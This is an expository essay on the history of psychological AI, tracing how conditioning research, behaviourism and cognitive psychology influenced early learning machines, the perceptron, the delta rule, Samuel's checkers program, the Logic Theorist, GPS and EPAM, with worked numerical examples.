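# Psychological AI: how theories of learning and thinking shaped machine learning, and whether machines should imitate human thought

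## What psychological AI means

Psychological artificial intelligence (AI) uses theories and findings about mental processes, such as how people and animals learn, remember, reason and decide, to build algorithms. The idea is as old as AI as an academic field, which historians usually date to 1956, when John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky organised a summer research project on the subject at Dartmouth College. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the pioneers looked for models in different places from the outset. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to reverse-engineer reasoning and problem solving, while Warren McCulloch and Frank Rosenblatt asked what a network of nerve cells could compute.

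Ideas from psychology have since entered computing in several ways. Research on how animals learn from reward contributed to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts them to increase a numerical reward. Studies of people solving puzzles led to programs that imitated their steps, and later to cognitive architectures, which are single programs meant to account for all of human thought. In the 1980s psychologists took up neural networks as models of memory and language. Today's language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, are also neural networks.

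This history raises two questions. The first is how much psychology has shaped machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through data or experience. The second is whether imitating human thought is a good way to build an intelligent machine.

### What counts as borrowing

In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) counts an algorithm as psychological AI only if its designers used a theory or finding about the mind to build it. A resemblance noticed afterwards does not count, however close. He also excludes algorithms based on the biology of the brain, such as image-recognition networks modelled on the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex, because they draw on anatomy rather than psychology. He does not count the reverse process either, in which researchers propose a statistical tool they already use as a theory of how people think.

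The test excludes even some methods that closely resemble psychological theories. One is nearest neighbours, a statistical method that classifies a new item by finding the most similar items among those whose class is already known. It resembles prototype theory, the psychological account on which people sort things into categories by similarity, and *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the methods that reflect the theory. But statisticians described nearest neighbours in 1951, and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch worked out prototype theory in the 1970s, so the method cannot have come from the theory, though the resemblance may be instructive.

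Gigerenzer's favourite ancestor of the computer is harder to classify as psychological AI. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce new mathematical tables for the decimal system. Following Adam Smith's account of the division of labour, he organised the work in three tiers: a few eminent mathematicians who devised formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis, and 70 to 80 unskilled workers who only added and multiplied. The project inspired Charles Babbage to replace such workers with machinery. Gigerenzer counts this as psychological AI because he includes social organisation among psychological principles. That seems generous, because although Babbage certainly used the model, a hierarchy of clerks has more to do with how offices are organised than with mental processes.

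Gigerenzer also offers a narrower definition, which restricts psychological AI to ill-defined problems that change over time, such as predicting what people will do. He expects psychology to help with these problems but to help little where the rules are fixed, as in chess. This restriction is better treated as a hypothesis about where the approach succeeds. As part of the definition, it would exclude every failure on a stable problem, as well as Simon's work on chess, which Gigerenzer himself describes as an early version of psychological AI.

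### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who combine psychology and AI have at least three different goals, and the same person may switch between them within a paragraph.

Some researchers want a program that explains the mind. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked on logic problems, then checked whether their program went through similar steps in a similar order. Because the program served as a theory of how people think, it had to get stuck where people got stuck. A program that solved every problem at once would have explained a student's thinking less well, even though it was better at logic.

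Others want to use ideas about the mind to build machines that work better. In the 1950s the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues studied how people discover an unknown concept. Participants saw cards that varied in features such as shape and colour, learned which cards belonged to the concept, and had to work out the rule, for instance "red squares". According to Ilievski and colleagues, these experiments inspired the first algorithms that learn decision trees, which sort cases by asking one question after another. People who use decision trees care whether the trees sort new cases correctly, and hardly any of them care whether a person would have asked the same questions.

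A third group judges a program by how human its behaviour looks. In the best-known example, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it may pass by methods that have nothing in common with thought.

The standard for judging a program depends on its aim. People tend to view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. The same bias in a program counts in its favour as an explanation of the mind, and may make it seem more human, but it is a defect in a medical adviser. Ilievski and colleagues make a related distinction between process and output. In their view, researchers who model cognition want a program to reach its answer as people do, but when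 people and machines work as a team, it is enough for the results to fit human concepts.

This confusion is easy to make with language models. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) tested them with instruments from human psychology, including tests of framing, the effect in the medical example, and the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a person makes up stories about ambiguous pictures. A model that answers such tests as people do could have picked up the pattern from the enormous quantity of human writing it learned from, without its designers using any psychology. Its answers would not make it psychological AI by Gigerenzer's criterion.

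Simon wanted the same programs to explain human thinking and perform well. He planned to analyse the rules of thumb that experts such as chess masters rely on, write them down exactly, and so make computers intelligent. In the 1950s, it was reasonable to expect that a program based on a good theory of how chess masters think would also play chess well.

### Association, conditioning and the schools of psychology

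Much of what AI took, or may have taken, from psychology concerns learning, and the oldest theory of learning is association. Two ideas are associated when the thought of one tends to bring up the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of salt and pepper. An association is weaker than a belief, so someone who thinks of green on hearing "toucan" need not believe that any toucan is green. Neither good reasons nor an offer of $50,000 will stop the thought of salt from bringing up pepper. On the traditional view, only further experience can weaken the link, for instance repeatedly encountering one thing without the other.

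Associative learning is the forming of such links through repeated experience, and experimenters have studied two main kinds. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov sounded a signal shortly before giving a dog food, and after enough pairings the dog salivated at the signal alone. The food came regardless of what the dog did. In operant, or instrumental, conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's behaviour. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when they performed the right action, such as lifting a lever, and the cats learned to repeat that action. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by an event that goes with it, such as the food in Pavlov's experiments or escape in Thorndike's.

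These experiments encouraged the school of behaviourism. John B. Watson, who coined the word, proposed in 1913 that psychologists stop investigating consciousness and study observable behaviour instead. B. F. Skinner later went further and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, ruled out inner physiological processes as well. He did not deny that they existed, but thought them irrelevant to predicting and controlling what an animal does. Edward Tolman, a less strict behaviourist, held that animals form something like a map of their surroundings, which guides their choices.

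Cognitive psychology displaced behaviourism in the 1960s. Cognitive psychologists study memory, attention and reasoning as ways of taking in, storing and using information. The computer was an obvious model for this, and *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) credits AI and computer science with a significant influence on the change. Some researchers based programs on theories of the mind while others based theories of the mind on computers, so a similarity between the two fields doesn't by itself show which influenced the other.

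### Networks, weights and two ways of training them

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. Input units receive the data, output units give the answer, and any hidden units lie in between. A unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a result. Training the network means changing the weights.

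Suppose a tiny network has to recognise birds. One input unit stands for "has wings" and another for "has fur", and their connections to a single output unit have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. A sparrow sets the wings unit to 1 and the fur unit to 0, so the output is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the prediction error, the gap between the right answer and the output, is 0.6. A simple training rule changes each weight by half the error multiplied by that unit's input. The weight for wings rises by 0.3 to 0.7, while the weight for fur stays at 0.3 because its input was 0. For the next sparrow, the output is 0.7 and the error shrinks to 0.3. A well-known theory of classical conditioning uses nearly the same arithmetic. Large networks have billions of weights and need more elaborate rules, but they also learn by reducing an error.

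The weights can be seen as associations, and connectionism is the view that thought arises from many units and their learned connections. Some researchers offer a network as a model of mental processes and others as a model of nerve cells, and Gigerenzer's test treats the two very differently. Ilievski and colleagues say that cognitive scientists proposed networks with several layers to explain how people generalise from examples. Gigerenzer says the biology of the brain inspired aspects of such networks, and gives psychology little credit.

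The bird network learned by supervised learning, from examples that come with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only a score. A supervised chess program might study thousands of positions, each paired with the move that a strong player chose. A reinforcement-learning program plays games and may get no feedback until the end, when it gains 1 point for a win or loses 1 for a defeat. It isn't told which of its forty moves led to the result, and it has to try unfamiliar moves now and then or it will never find better ones. Thorndike's cats similarly had to find the lever for themselves. Language models usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, with the actual next word as the correct answer, and many then receive further training with feedback or rewards.

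Around 1960, several builders of neural networks, including Rosenblatt, wrote about reward and punishment even though their machines learned from correct answers. Psychological vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that a machine works on a psychological principle.

### Two rival histories

Gigerenzer holds that the big successes of AI made little use of psychology. His examples include IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as well as image-recognition networks and the language model GPT-4. He thinks these systems owe little to research on how people play chess, see or use language. He sees this as a missed opportunity, and offers some simple forecasting algorithms as proof that psychology can help.

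Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the main methods of AI "were borrowed from psychology" and inherited its faults. They trace reinforcement learning to behaviourism, deep learning (training networks with many layers) to cognitive psychology, and methods that build new skills on old ones to constructivism, the view that learners assemble knowledge from what they already know. Behaviourists ignored the inner organisation of knowledge, and cognitive psychologists could not observe it directly. Eponon and colleagues blame this inheritance for the trouble current systems have recombining familiar parts, as people do when they turn the thought "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John".

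Gigerenzer and Eponon and colleagues are partly counting different things, since he lists finished systems and they list families of methods. They also disagree, without saying so, about what counts as evidence. Eponon and colleagues rely heavily on parallels. They compare habit formation to the way a reinforcement-learning program settles into a fixed way of acting, and human attention to the "attention" mechanism of a neural network. By Gigerenzer's test, such parallels establish nothing until someone shows that the designers were working with the psychological theory. He says little about reinforcement learning. He grants that a few textbooks cover behaviourist learning theory in depth, but says that they do so to point out similarities and differences, not to design algorithms. His claim can be checked, because the developers of reinforcement learning left a detailed account of what they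 had read.

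## Conditioning and the first learning machines, 1898–1960

The idea behind reinforcement learning goes back to Edward Thorndike, who published his experiments on cats in 1898. He timed how long each hungry cat took to escape from a box. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to work the lever. On later trials it escaped sooner, but the times fell slowly and unevenly, with no sudden drop to suggest that the cat had understood the mechanism. Thorndike concluded that success had gradually strengthened the response that worked, while the useless ones faded.

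In 1911 Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat them when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and a stronger feeling produces a larger change. The computer scientist Andrew Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, identifies the law with learning by trial and error, which he calls the basic principle of his field.

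Ivan Pavlov collected dogs' saliva through an opening in the cheek so that he could count the drops that a signal produced. If he kept giving a trained dog the signal without food, the flow dwindled, an effect known as extinction, but it partly returned after a rest. Pavlov believed that any sight, sound, smell or touch would serve as the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his dogs acquired only a new trigger for an existing reflex, whereas Thorndike's cats learned actions that were not reflexes.

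B. F. Skinner, who extended Thorndike's approach from the 1930s on, counted responses, such as how many times a minute a rat pressed a lever that released food. By rewarding small steps he could build up elaborate behaviour, and he taught pigeons to play simple tunes on a four-key piano. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) describes Project Pigeon, Skinner's 1943 attempt to use the method to guide bombs. He rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at the right target on aerial photographs, and planned to put them in the nose of a bomb, where they would steer by pecking at a live image of the target on a screen. The military never deployed them, but Skinner became convinced that the pigeon was an ideal laboratory animal, because it was practical and "can be made into a machine". He later explained human language by the same principle of reward, and the linguist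 Noam Chomsky attacked him for it.

Psychologists had already been building machines that learned by conditioning for more than a decade when Skinner began training his pigeons. Crair considers the pigeons an overlooked forerunner of AI.

### Lamps, magnets and a mechanical rat

The psychologist Clark Hull wanted to show that learning requires neither living tissue nor a soul. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he read Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* in translation just before he moved to Yale in 1929, and some of its ideas strongly influenced him. That year he and a chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced an electrical model of the conditioned reflex. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) describes how it worked.

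Pressing a button that stood for food lit a lamp that stood for saliva. A second button stood for the bell, and at first it had no visible effect. But pressing it for a couple of seconds warmed a U-shaped tube of toluene, which expanded and pushed up a column of mercury until it closed a contact. If the experimenter then pressed the food button, current ran through that contact and warmed a second tube, where the mercury rose to touch a wire from the bell button. For a while afterwards, the bell button lit the lamp on its own.

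Baernstein's model had a weakness as a test of Pavlov's theory. One of Pavlov's principles was that a dog fed while a bell and a light are presented together will later respond to either alone. Another was that an untrained signal may also produce a weaker response, because the effect of training spreads. In Baernstein's circuit, a further button lit the lamp after training whether or not the experimenter had included it in the training. This fitted both principles, so the circuit could not help anyone choose between them. Hull then worked with an engineer, Robert Krueger, on a circuit of storage cells that came closer to the theory. The cells charged during training, ran down during extinction and partly recovered by themselves.

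Other builders turned to trial and error. In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson hung an iron pendulum among three electromagnets of different strengths and made the weakest one the goal. The pendulum swung to whichever magnet pulled hardest. An automatic device weakened that magnet if it was the wrong one and strengthened it if it was the goal. The pendulum needed six swings to reach the goal in the first round, four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. Ellson had set out to reproduce this sequence, which Hull had calculated in 1930 for an imaginary animal, so the agreement is not surprising, and neither man was matching data from a real animal.

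The best-known machine of the decade was a motor-driven "rat" on three wheels, by the engineer Thomas Ross and the psychologist Stevenson Smith. Its maze had twelve forks, each with one blind turn. On the first run the machine entered every blind turn and backed out, while a rotating disc with twelve tabs recorded the correct turn at each fork. On the second run it made no mistakes. A real rat takes many runs to improve that much, so the machine learned too quickly to be a faithful model of one. It was still a counterexample to the claim, made by critics such as the psychologist William McDougall, that no machine could change its behaviour on the basis of memory.

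Ross hoped to test psychological theories by building machines that followed them and comparing the machines' behaviour with that of living creatures. Gerd Gigerenzer counts work as borrowing from psychology if the designer used a theory of the mind, and Ross's work meets that standard. The machines had no practical use, and their builders did not expect them to have any.

### Turing's child machine

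Alan Turing wanted a machine that could do useful intellectual work, and he thought that educating one might be easier than writing out every instruction. In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganized machine" that training organizes. He also discussed training simple machines by reward and punishment. In his pleasure-pain design, a machine that reaches a state with no instruction for what to do next picks an action at random and provisionally adds it to its table of instructions. A pain signal cancels all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

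Turing (1950) proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment in the paper that introduced his imitation test. He suggested programming a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teaching it. He compared the child's mind to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

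Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Picking one letter out of 26 can take five yes-or-no answers, so even an ideal guesser who knew nothing about English might need 5,000 answers to find a text of 1,000 letters. Turing concluded that the machine also needed "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher could tell it things in some symbolic language.

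Turing probably did not take his ideas about learning machines from laboratory psychology. His 1950 discussion of them appeals to the ordinary teaching of children and names no psychologist. His rule of reward and punishment resembles Thorndike's law of effect, but he could have arrived at it from his experience of school.

### Networks that learned from reward

Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student, worked much closer to the psychologists. According to History of Information's *Marvin Minsky's SNARC, Possibly the First Artificial Self-Learning Machine*, he built his machine at Harvard's Psychological Laboratories and had it running by January 1952. The connections in its randomly wired network followed an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that links between nerve cells grow stronger through use. A reward strengthened the pathways that the machine had used most recently.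 (Hull's devices and the mechanical rat have a better claim to be first.)

SNARC simulated a rat in a maze, and it barely worked. The University of Houston's radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity attributes this to the timing of the reward, because strengthening the latest steps may miss the earlier ones that led to success. Minsky later named this the credit assignment problem, and it arises whenever a learner's reward comes late.

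In 1954, the year Minsky described a reward-trained network in his doctoral thesis, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated one on a digital computer. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Barto writes that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first learning program on any digital computer. He says its algorithm was based on instrumental conditioning, and that the reinforcement theories of Thorndike and Skinner inspired the earliest learning systems generally. Gigerenzer's view that AI made little use of psychology is therefore hard to defend for this first generation, though it is easier to defend when applied to what the early systems achieved.

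Farley and Clark soon lost interest in reward. Near the end of their 1954 paper, they said they hoped such networks would learn to classify patterns and generalise to new ones. Their next paper, in 1955, dealt only with classification and generalisation, which can be studied without rewards.

### The perceptron and the delta rule

The perceptron's strength was also classification. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented it in *The Perceptron* (1958), published in *Psychological Review*, where he asked how a brain stores what it has learned. Some theorists thought that it keeps coded images and compares them with whatever it sees. Rosenblatt sided with those who held that it keeps only new connections, so that a familiar sight sets off the right response without any comparison. He cited Hull as one example of this tradition, but took more from Hebb and from the economist Friedrich Hayek,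 who had also written on the mind.

In Rosenblatt's design, light falls on a "retina" of sensitive points. Wires run at random from these points to a layer of association units, and each unit fires if the signals reaching it add up to at least a fixed threshold. The association units feed response units, which compete until only one remains active. The machine's first response to a picture is more or less random. The association units that were active then gain strength, so the same picture is more likely to produce the same response next time.

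Rosenblatt worked out mathematically how well such a machine should learn, and simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed his main predictions. If the pictures were random scatters of dots in arbitrary classes, the machine could learn the ones it had seen but could only guess about new ones. If the pictures within each class were similar, as squares are to other squares, then with enough experience it would do as well on new pictures as on old ones. Rosenblatt (1962) still insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventors of recognition machines were free to borrow its principles. Because the perceptron draws on physiology as much as on psychology, it belongs on both sides of Gigerenzer's distinction between brain and mind.

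Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two engineers at Stanford University, developed a similar network but were far less interested in brains. *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) describes Adaline, a machine about the size of a lunch pail. An operator drew a crude pattern on a grid of 16 switches, each set to +1 or −1, and set another switch to the desired answer. A meter showed the error. The operator then turned 17 knobs, one for each switch and one for an extra input fixed at +1, adjusting each to remove one seventeenth of the error. Widrow and Hoff noted that this routine required no thought.

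Their procedure, now called the delta rule or the least mean squares rule, is the one that trained the bird network, where the rate was one half:

change in weight = rate × (target − output) × input

A smaller Adaline with three switches and the fixed input has four weights, which all start at 0, and the matching rate is 1/4. Pattern A sets the switches to +1, +1 and −1, and its target is +1. The output is 0, so the error is 1, and each weight changes by 0.25 × 1 × its input. The weights for the fixed input and the first two switches rise to 0.25, and the third switch's weight falls to −0.25. Pattern A now gives an output of exactly 1.

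Pattern B has the same inputs as A except that the second switch is −1, and B's target is −1. With the new weights the output is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so each weight changes by 0.25 × (−1.5) × its input, which is −0.375 where the input is +1 and +0.375 where it is −1.

| | Start | After training on A | After training on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, fixed input | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
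| Weight, switch 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Weight, switch 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Weight, switch 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Output for A (target +1) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output for B (target −1) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Learning pattern B has lowered the output for pattern A to 0.25, though its sign is still correct. Repeating the two patterns shrinks the remaining error. The second switch, the only one that distinguishes the patterns, already has the largest weight.

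Widrow and Hoff developed the rule in engineering, building on statistics and on numerical methods for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Twelve years later, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of classical conditioning that resembles the rule.

### Trial and error without trials

In the late 1970s Barto and his student Richard Sutton searched this literature for a machine that learned by the law of effect. To their surprise, most of the researchers who said they had built one had built something else. Widrow and Hoff, for example, compared their method to a boss who "continually seeks a better worker by trial and error", but in Barto's judgement they were describing the correction of errors against a known answer.

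In the passage Barto quotes from Widrow and Hoff, the boss does experiment in a sense, adjusting the worker's settings slightly and watching a meter to see whether the average error falls. But the meter can show an error only because someone has supplied the correct output. The worker never tries an answer to see what happens, as Thorndike's cats did.

Barto puts Rosenblatt's perceptron in the same group, which is fair as a description of how people came to train it. But Rosenblatt distinguished two kinds of experiment. In one, the experimenter forced the machine to give the desired response. In the other, which he called trial-and-error learning, the experimenter let the machine respond and then applied reward or punishment. He thought perceptrons could learn either way.

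Barto blames part of the confusion on the phrase "trial and error", because the "error" is really an evaluation, and he suggests "trial-and-evaluation" instead. The choice of tasks probably also helped to hide the difference between evaluation and correction. When a machine has only two possible answers, telling it that one is wrong also tells it that the other is right, so a punishment gives it as much information as a correction.

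If there are 100 possible answers, a learner told only that its answer is wrong still has 99 candidates. The delta rule cannot learn from rewards alone, because it needs a target to subtract the output from, and a reward measures how good an action was without identifying the best one. The learner has to try unfamiliar actions and remember which ones worked in which situations. Barto therefore describes reinforcement learning as a combination of search and memory, and Thorndike had called his own version "learning by selecting and connecting".

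Evaluation makes up for this slowness because the judge needn't know the answer. Barto's example is movement. Someone can tell whether a reach for a cup succeeded without knowing anything about the nerve signals that moved the arm, and nobody could write down the correct signals for a machine to copy.

### Samuel's checkers program

One early program did learn well by trial and error. Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which he described in 1959, improved by playing against itself, without an expert telling it the right moves. It scored each position with a weighted sum of board features and chose moves by looking several steps ahead. Samuel measured its progress by its advantage in pieces, which correlates closely with winning.

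The program adjusted its formula by comparing the scores it gave to positions at different points in the game. Suppose it scores the current position at 1 and has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions that score 5 and 0, and after the second, between positions that score 3 and 4. A sensible opponent will choose the lower score, so the moves are worth 0 and 3. The program plays the second move and changes the weights in its formula to bring the current position's score closer to 3, on the assumption that scores from later in the game are more reliable.

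The gap between 1 and 3 is an error, much like Adaline's, but the target is the program's own later estimate instead of one supplied by a teacher. This eased the credit assignment problem that had hampered Minsky's machine, because the program could raise the score of a good early position before the game ended. Sutton's temporal-difference learning later refined the same idea. Barto counts Samuel among the strong influences on reinforcement learning, but he does not trace the checkers program itself to any theory of animal learning.

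Few researchers followed Samuel's lead. Most came to see trial and error as a weak method and abandoned work on learning in favour of programs that reasoned with symbols.

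## Programs that simulate human problem solving, 1955–1976

Programs that reason with symbols need a theory of what happens between a question and its answer, and the stricter behaviourists had declined to offer one. Noam Chomsky made the best-known case that psychology needed such a theory. His *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959) argued that Skinner's explanation of speech by reinforcement was empty.

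Skinner's terms were clear in his laboratory, where the stimulus was a flash of light, the response a press on a bar, and the reinforcer a pellet of food, but they became vague when he applied them to speech. He treated the remark "Dutch", made in front of a painting, as a response to subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky pointed out that the viewer might equally have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, and Skinner would then have had to name a different property as the stimulus. Since nobody can identify the stimulus until the viewer has spoken, the theory cannot predict what the viewer will say. Skinner also spoke of reinforcement when people talk to themselves, or when writers reach readers centuries later. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean little more than that X wants or likes Y.

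Chomsky also cited experiments in which rats that had explored a maze without reward made far fewer errors, once food appeared, than rats that had not explored it. In others, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. These findings count against the view that learning requires satisfying a bodily need such as hunger, but Chomsky acknowledged that Skinner did not hold that view. The charge of emptiness was more damaging to Skinner. Chomsky offered only a sketch of an alternative, but he insisted that one would expect to need knowledge of the internal structure of a complex organism "(or machine)" to predict what it will do.

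Behaviourism also had an older weakness. Edward Tolman saw that goals guide behaviour but never explained how a goal leads to an action, and a rival, Edwin Guthrie, accused him of leaving his rat "buried in thought". Anderson (1993), a psychologist who also built models of thinking, credits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with the first coherent analysis of problem solving.

### The Logic Theorist

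Simon learned to program an IBM computer in the summer of 1954, and soon began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein infer that a new tool, rather than new data, suggested the theory. Simon largely agreed when they put this to him, but added that only people who were already wondering how to describe human decision makers would have thought of using a computer this way. Newell brought another influence, having studied with the mathematician George Pólya, who worked on heuristics, the rules of thumb that help people find a proof.

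Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program works backwards, so if it has to prove B and already knows that A implies B, it tries to prove A. It also checks whether the statement is a known theorem with different expressions in place of its letters. Before the program ran on a machine, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students acted it out, each playing one subroutine.

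According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. Newell and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a paper, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

The Logic Theorist's achievement was to find proofs without exhaustive search. Trying everything would have meant examining a number of possibilities with hundreds or thousands of digits, whereas the program typically examined about 50 branches for its harder proofs. In *Human Problem Solving*, their review of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell considered this selectiveness the central process in human problem solving too. They had deliberately made almost no use of the computer's fast arithmetic.

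The Logic Theorist's success showed that reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns are enough to find proofs, so a person finding a proof need not be doing anything more mysterious. It did not show that people find proofs in the same way, and Simon and Newell wrote that this claim had rested on "slender evidence". Part of that evidence was that the program's success with a problem, like a student's, depended on which problems it had been given before. Other programmers soon wrote faster provers, and when critics called the Logic Theorist primitive, Simon replied that he had set out to study the mind.

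### Means-ends analysis

In 1957 the same team found a more general method and built it into the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operator (a permitted move) that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied to the present state, the program sets a subgoal of changing the state so that it can. This procedure is called means-ends analysis. The psychologist Karl Duncker had described it in people before anyone programmed it.

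For each new subject, programmers had to give GPS a set of operators and a table showing which operators affect which differences. For logic, the operators were rules for rewriting expressions. In a short run from *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the program has to turn R · (¬P ⊃ Q) ("R, and if not P then Q") into (Q ∨ P) · R ("Q or P, and R").

| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applies |
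|---|---|---|
| R · (¬P ⊃ Q) | R is on the wrong side | The two sides of an "and" may change places |
| (¬P ⊃ Q) · R | The left part has ⊃ instead of ∨ | "If A then B" may become "not A, or B" |
| (P ∨ Q) · R | P and Q are in the wrong order | The two sides of an "or" may change places |
| (Q ∨ P) · R | None | |

The second step took two attempts. GPS's subgoal was to repair only the left part, and it first chose a rule that turns an "and" into an "or". That rule needs an "and", but the left part had a ⊃. GPS therefore set a further subgoal of removing the ⊃, but rejected the rule because this subgoal was no easier than the difficulty it had started with.

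Means-ends analysis was the centre of Simon and Newell's theory for about a decade. They then concluded from evidence on a wider range of tasks that it was a special case of a broader process, in which a person uses whatever information is available in a problem to decide where to search next. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly worked on the inflexibility that kept problem-solving programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. That work led to the cognitive architecture Soar.

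### What thinking aloud could show

Newell and Simon, like Duncker before them, asked people to think aloud. They compared a transcript of what each person said with the program's trace, the list of goals and operators it had gone through. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate the reading of such transcripts with a program that inferred from a person's words what that person knew at each moment.

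One of the tasks was a puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In another column, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is 0, E is 9. People who solve the puzzle fill in the letters in much the same order, starting with T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and then O. The nine remaining digits can be assigned to the nine remaining letters in 362,880 ways. Simon and Newell estimated that someone who tried five a minute would need a month, but many people finish within ten minutes.

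A program that always works on the most constrained column fills in the letters in the same order as the human solver. This match is weaker evidence than it seems that the two think alike, because anyone using that heuristic on the same puzzle would follow that order. Simon and Newell thought that records of people solving problems revealed a great deal about the task but only a few facts about the solver: that people take one step at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need 5 or 10 seconds to store a new one in long-term memory.

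Chess supplied better evidence, because people don't search for moves in the most efficient way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves to its end, return to the position on the board, and start again with another line. A program can search more efficiently by keeping a list of all the positions it has reached and always continuing from the most promising. Simon and a colleague built a program that searched this way to find checkmates, and it did better than the human method. Simon and Newell explained that people don't search like this because they can't keep such a list in mind. A theory that includes a small short-term memory predicts this inefficiency, unlike a theory of ideal chess. But the same result gave programmers who only wanted to win at chess a reason not to copy people.

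Critics complained that Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail on only three kinds of task, logic, chess and letter puzzles, all of them tidy. They also objected that the theory covered only what happens after the solver has decided how to look at the problem. Simon and Newell gave an example of how much that decision matters. A tennis club is planning a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants to know the smallest possible number of matches. Searching through all the ways of pairing the players would be hopeless, but the answer is easy to find by counting the losers. Each match eliminates one player and 108 must be eliminated, so the tournament needs 108 matches however the players are paired. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers to how people find a useful way of looking at a problem. They rejected the further claim that nothing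 remains to be solved once a person has found it, since people still struggle with their second and third chess problems.

### Memorising syllables and discovering concepts

Edward Feigenbaum and Simon applied the same approach to one of the oldest experiments in psychology, memorising nonsense syllables. Their program EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer, grows a branching set of tests that sorts the syllables. If its only test is whether the first letter is D, DAX goes one way and KIR the other. If DUP then ends up in the same place as DAX, the program looks for a letter on which the two differ and adds a test for it. Similar syllables therefore take longer to learn than dissimilar ones, as they do for people. EPAM can also forget without erasing anything, because a new test may send an old syllable down the wrong branch. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification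 of Human-Machine Systems*, describe it as one of the earliest cognitive models. It predicts how fast people learn syllables from how familiar, meaningful and similar they are.

Both psychology and the way computers work shaped EPAM. It learns one thing at a time, so the amount it learns is roughly proportional to the time it spends. Simon later explained that because computers work serially, it had been natural to suppose that people do too.

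Laboratory research on how people form concepts also led to the decision tree, a method that programmers still use. In 1958 the US Social Science Research Council held a summer institute on simulating thought. According to the council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, the participants learned the language of the Logic Theorist and discussed whether simulation could help to explain how people form concepts, the question that Jerome Bruner had studied with his cards. The psychologist Earl Hunt took up that question, and in 1966 he, Janet Marin and Philip Stone published their Concept Learning System. It starts from examples that do or do not belong to a concept, divides them by one feature, and treats each group in the same way until no group mixes members with non-members. These divisions form a decision tree.

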